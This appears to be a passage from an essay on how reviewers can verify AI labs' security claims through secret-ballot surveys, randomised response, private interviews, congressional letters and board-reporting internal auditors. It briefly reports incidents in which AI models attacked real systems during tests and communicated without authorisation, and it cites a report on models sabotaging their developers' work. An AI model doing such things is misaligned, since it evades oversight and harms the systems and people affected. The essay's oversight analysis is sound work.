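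Fear of reprisals could still distort the result, so an outside organisation should run the survey as a secret ballot and give the company only the totals. Even then, the people who know about a problem may not answer. Suppose three of 200 employees know about a gap and everyone has a 75% chance of answering. The chance that at least one of the three answers is 98%. If fear cuts their chance of answering to 20% each and everyone else's stays the same, the chance of hearing from at least one of them falls to 49%. The overall response rate would fall only from 75% to about 74%, too small a drop for outsiders to notice.

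Publishing response rates by team would help, but in a team of three it could reveal who stayed silent. The organisation running the ballot could check small teams' response rates privately and say publicly whether any were much lower than the rest.

Survey researchers can also protect people with randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or just the result of the coin flip, but the total still shows roughly how common the behaviour is. If 30% of 200 employees had skipped a required approval, about 130 would answer "yes", clearly more than the 100 expected if nobody had. But if only three people had seen a fault, the expected number would be 101.5, and chance alone commonly moves the total by seven either way. A lab could therefore use the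 method to learn whether a bad habit is common, but would need an ordinary secret ballot to find a gap that few people know about.

A lab could also test its survey by planting a harmless fault beforehand. If nobody mentioned the fault, the survey would probably miss real ones too.

### Interviews in private

An interviewer can ask what an employee means by "approved" or which log would settle the matter, which a questionnaire can't do. Researchers who study how countries could verify agreements on AI also treat people as a source of evidence. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among the ten methods it examines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, three of which rely on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes,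 rather than on monitoring computer chips. To hide a large AI project, a government would have to keep the people working on it quiet as well as conceal the machines.

Weapons inspections in Iraq show how private interviews can fail. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave its inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, inside or outside the country. The following March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on its terms. The scientists had reason to fear their government whether or not it had weapons, so their refusals were weak evidence that it was hiding any. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

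An AI lab's employees have much less to fear, but a nervous engineer might also refuse an interview for reasons unrelated to what they know. Reviewers should therefore report refusals without treating them as admissions. They should also make sure that agreeing to an interview attracts as little attention as possible, for example by interviewing everyone in a department or choosing people at random.

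The value of staff interviews depends a lot on who chooses the interviewees. METR's (2025) review of an earlier Anthropic report drew on interviews with "key employees". Such people know the subject best, but they may also have helped to write the report or build the safeguards it describes, and a company that wanted to control the answers would offer its most reassuring staff. Suppose again that three of 200 employees know about a gap. A reviewer who interviews 15 people at random has only a 21% chance of meeting any of the three. If the three are among 20 people whose work involves access to the weights, and the reviewer chooses 15 of those 20, the chance is 99%. Even if each of the three had only a 50% chance of mentioning the gap if interviewed, the reviewer would have about a 76% chance of hearing of it. The company should therefore give reviewers a full list of staff and their duties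 and let them choose whom to interview.

METR's people work in Anthropic's offices, which makes informal conversations with staff easier. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also supplied their equipment. This helps protect secrets, but a company can normally see who sends messages on its own machines, so an employee who wanted to speak in confidence would need another way to reach the evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

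Staff may also lack legal protection for what they tell visiting evaluators, since California's SB 53 may not cover it. A lab could fix this by agreeing in a contract to release staff from confidentiality when they speak to its evaluators and to treat what they say as a protected report. The evaluators would still have to keep technical secrets, because an engineer's honest answer might describe a way to get access to the model's weights.

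Reviewers can also make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. During METR's review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, outsiders would have known to ask why. Interviewers could do the same by announcing in advance how many people they planned to interview and on which subjects, then publishing how many agreed.

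Publishing these numbers would partly address an objection from Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the world can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Claims about particular security controls are easier to test, so an interviewer has less excuse for publishing only a verdict. A statement such as "We asked 18 of the 20 people with access, 16 agreed to talk, and none had seen an unapproved request" would help a thief very little.

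### Asking whether anyone had warned the company

Members of Congress have written to Anthropic to find out what its staff knew. On 10 August 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests, a group led by Representative Greg Casar asked, among other questions, whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) wrote that the reply had not fully answered this question or most of the others, and asked for complete answers by 15 September.

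An incomplete answer doesn't show that somebody had given a warning. The company might not have known whether anyone had, since a worried remark in a chat channel is hard to find afterwards, and lawyers often advise against a flat "no" that one forgotten message could disprove. But a clear "no" would have been useful, because any employee who had given a warning would have known that the company had told Congress something false.

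Casar's other question about staff was better designed. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside security firm, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, including unexpected outbound network traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Full answers would help show whether anyone could have seen the problem, but not whether staff felt free to speak about it.

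OpenAI's experience shows why he didn't ask only about warnings. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, about eight weeks later, apparently because the people who could act on what the team had seen didn't learn how significant it was. An interviewer who asked these employees whether they knew of a security failure might have got an honest "no". Asking whether they had seen anything unexpected would probably have worked better.

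Another weakness of a letter is that the company answers for its staff. Managers can report only what employees have told them, and they choose the wording. A congressional committee with subpoena power could question employees directly, and lying to it can be a crime. Such questioning would put more pressure on the company but also on the employees, who would need their own lawyers. Private interviews are therefore a better way to look for problems before an incident.

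### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that labs set up a permanent unit to do this kind of checking. The unit would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett thought it could find risk management that wasn't working, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

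The reporting line is especially important at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. An auditor who worked for either of them would be checking a boss's decision. Under Schuett's proposal, the auditor would have a right to see records and a duty to ask questions, and would report to somebody other than management.

Anthropic came close to this in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed whether the company's models might deliberately undermine its work. Anthropic published an internal review of the report by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, along with a review by METR. It showed the redacted passages to its Alignment Stress-Testing team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).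 The public could therefore read a review that the company had requested from employees who could see the evidence.

METR also received an unredacted draft of the internal review. This is a useful safeguard, because an outsider with the draft can notice if managers soften the criticism before publication. But the exercise covered misaligned AI, not the theft of weights, and Anthropic didn't describe the team as an audit unit reporting to the board.

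Teams may tidy up before internal auditors arrive, so the auditors need to make some visits unannounced. Managers may punish an auditor who finds too much, so the board, not the chief executive, should appoint, pay and dismiss the head of the audit unit. The auditors may also grow too friendly with the people they examine. The profession's standards require an outside assessment of every internal audit unit at least once every five years, though that is a long time for an AI lab.

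Internal auditors normally report only to the board, which is the main limitation for the public. For their work to become evidence, the lab would have to publish something, such as which controls they tested, how many serious faults remain open and how long each has been open. The board could leave out what the faults are. Readers would still have to trust the directors, but if the directors signed a false statement, the auditors, the security team and a later outside reviewer could all recognise that it was false.

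Internal auditors could also protect an employee better than a survey or an interview could. If an engineer told them about an automated program that read weights without approval, they could request the approval records for every automated program as part of a routine audit. If the program had a legitimate exception, they could drop the matter without involving the board. Otherwise, they could cite the logs as evidence without naming the engineer.
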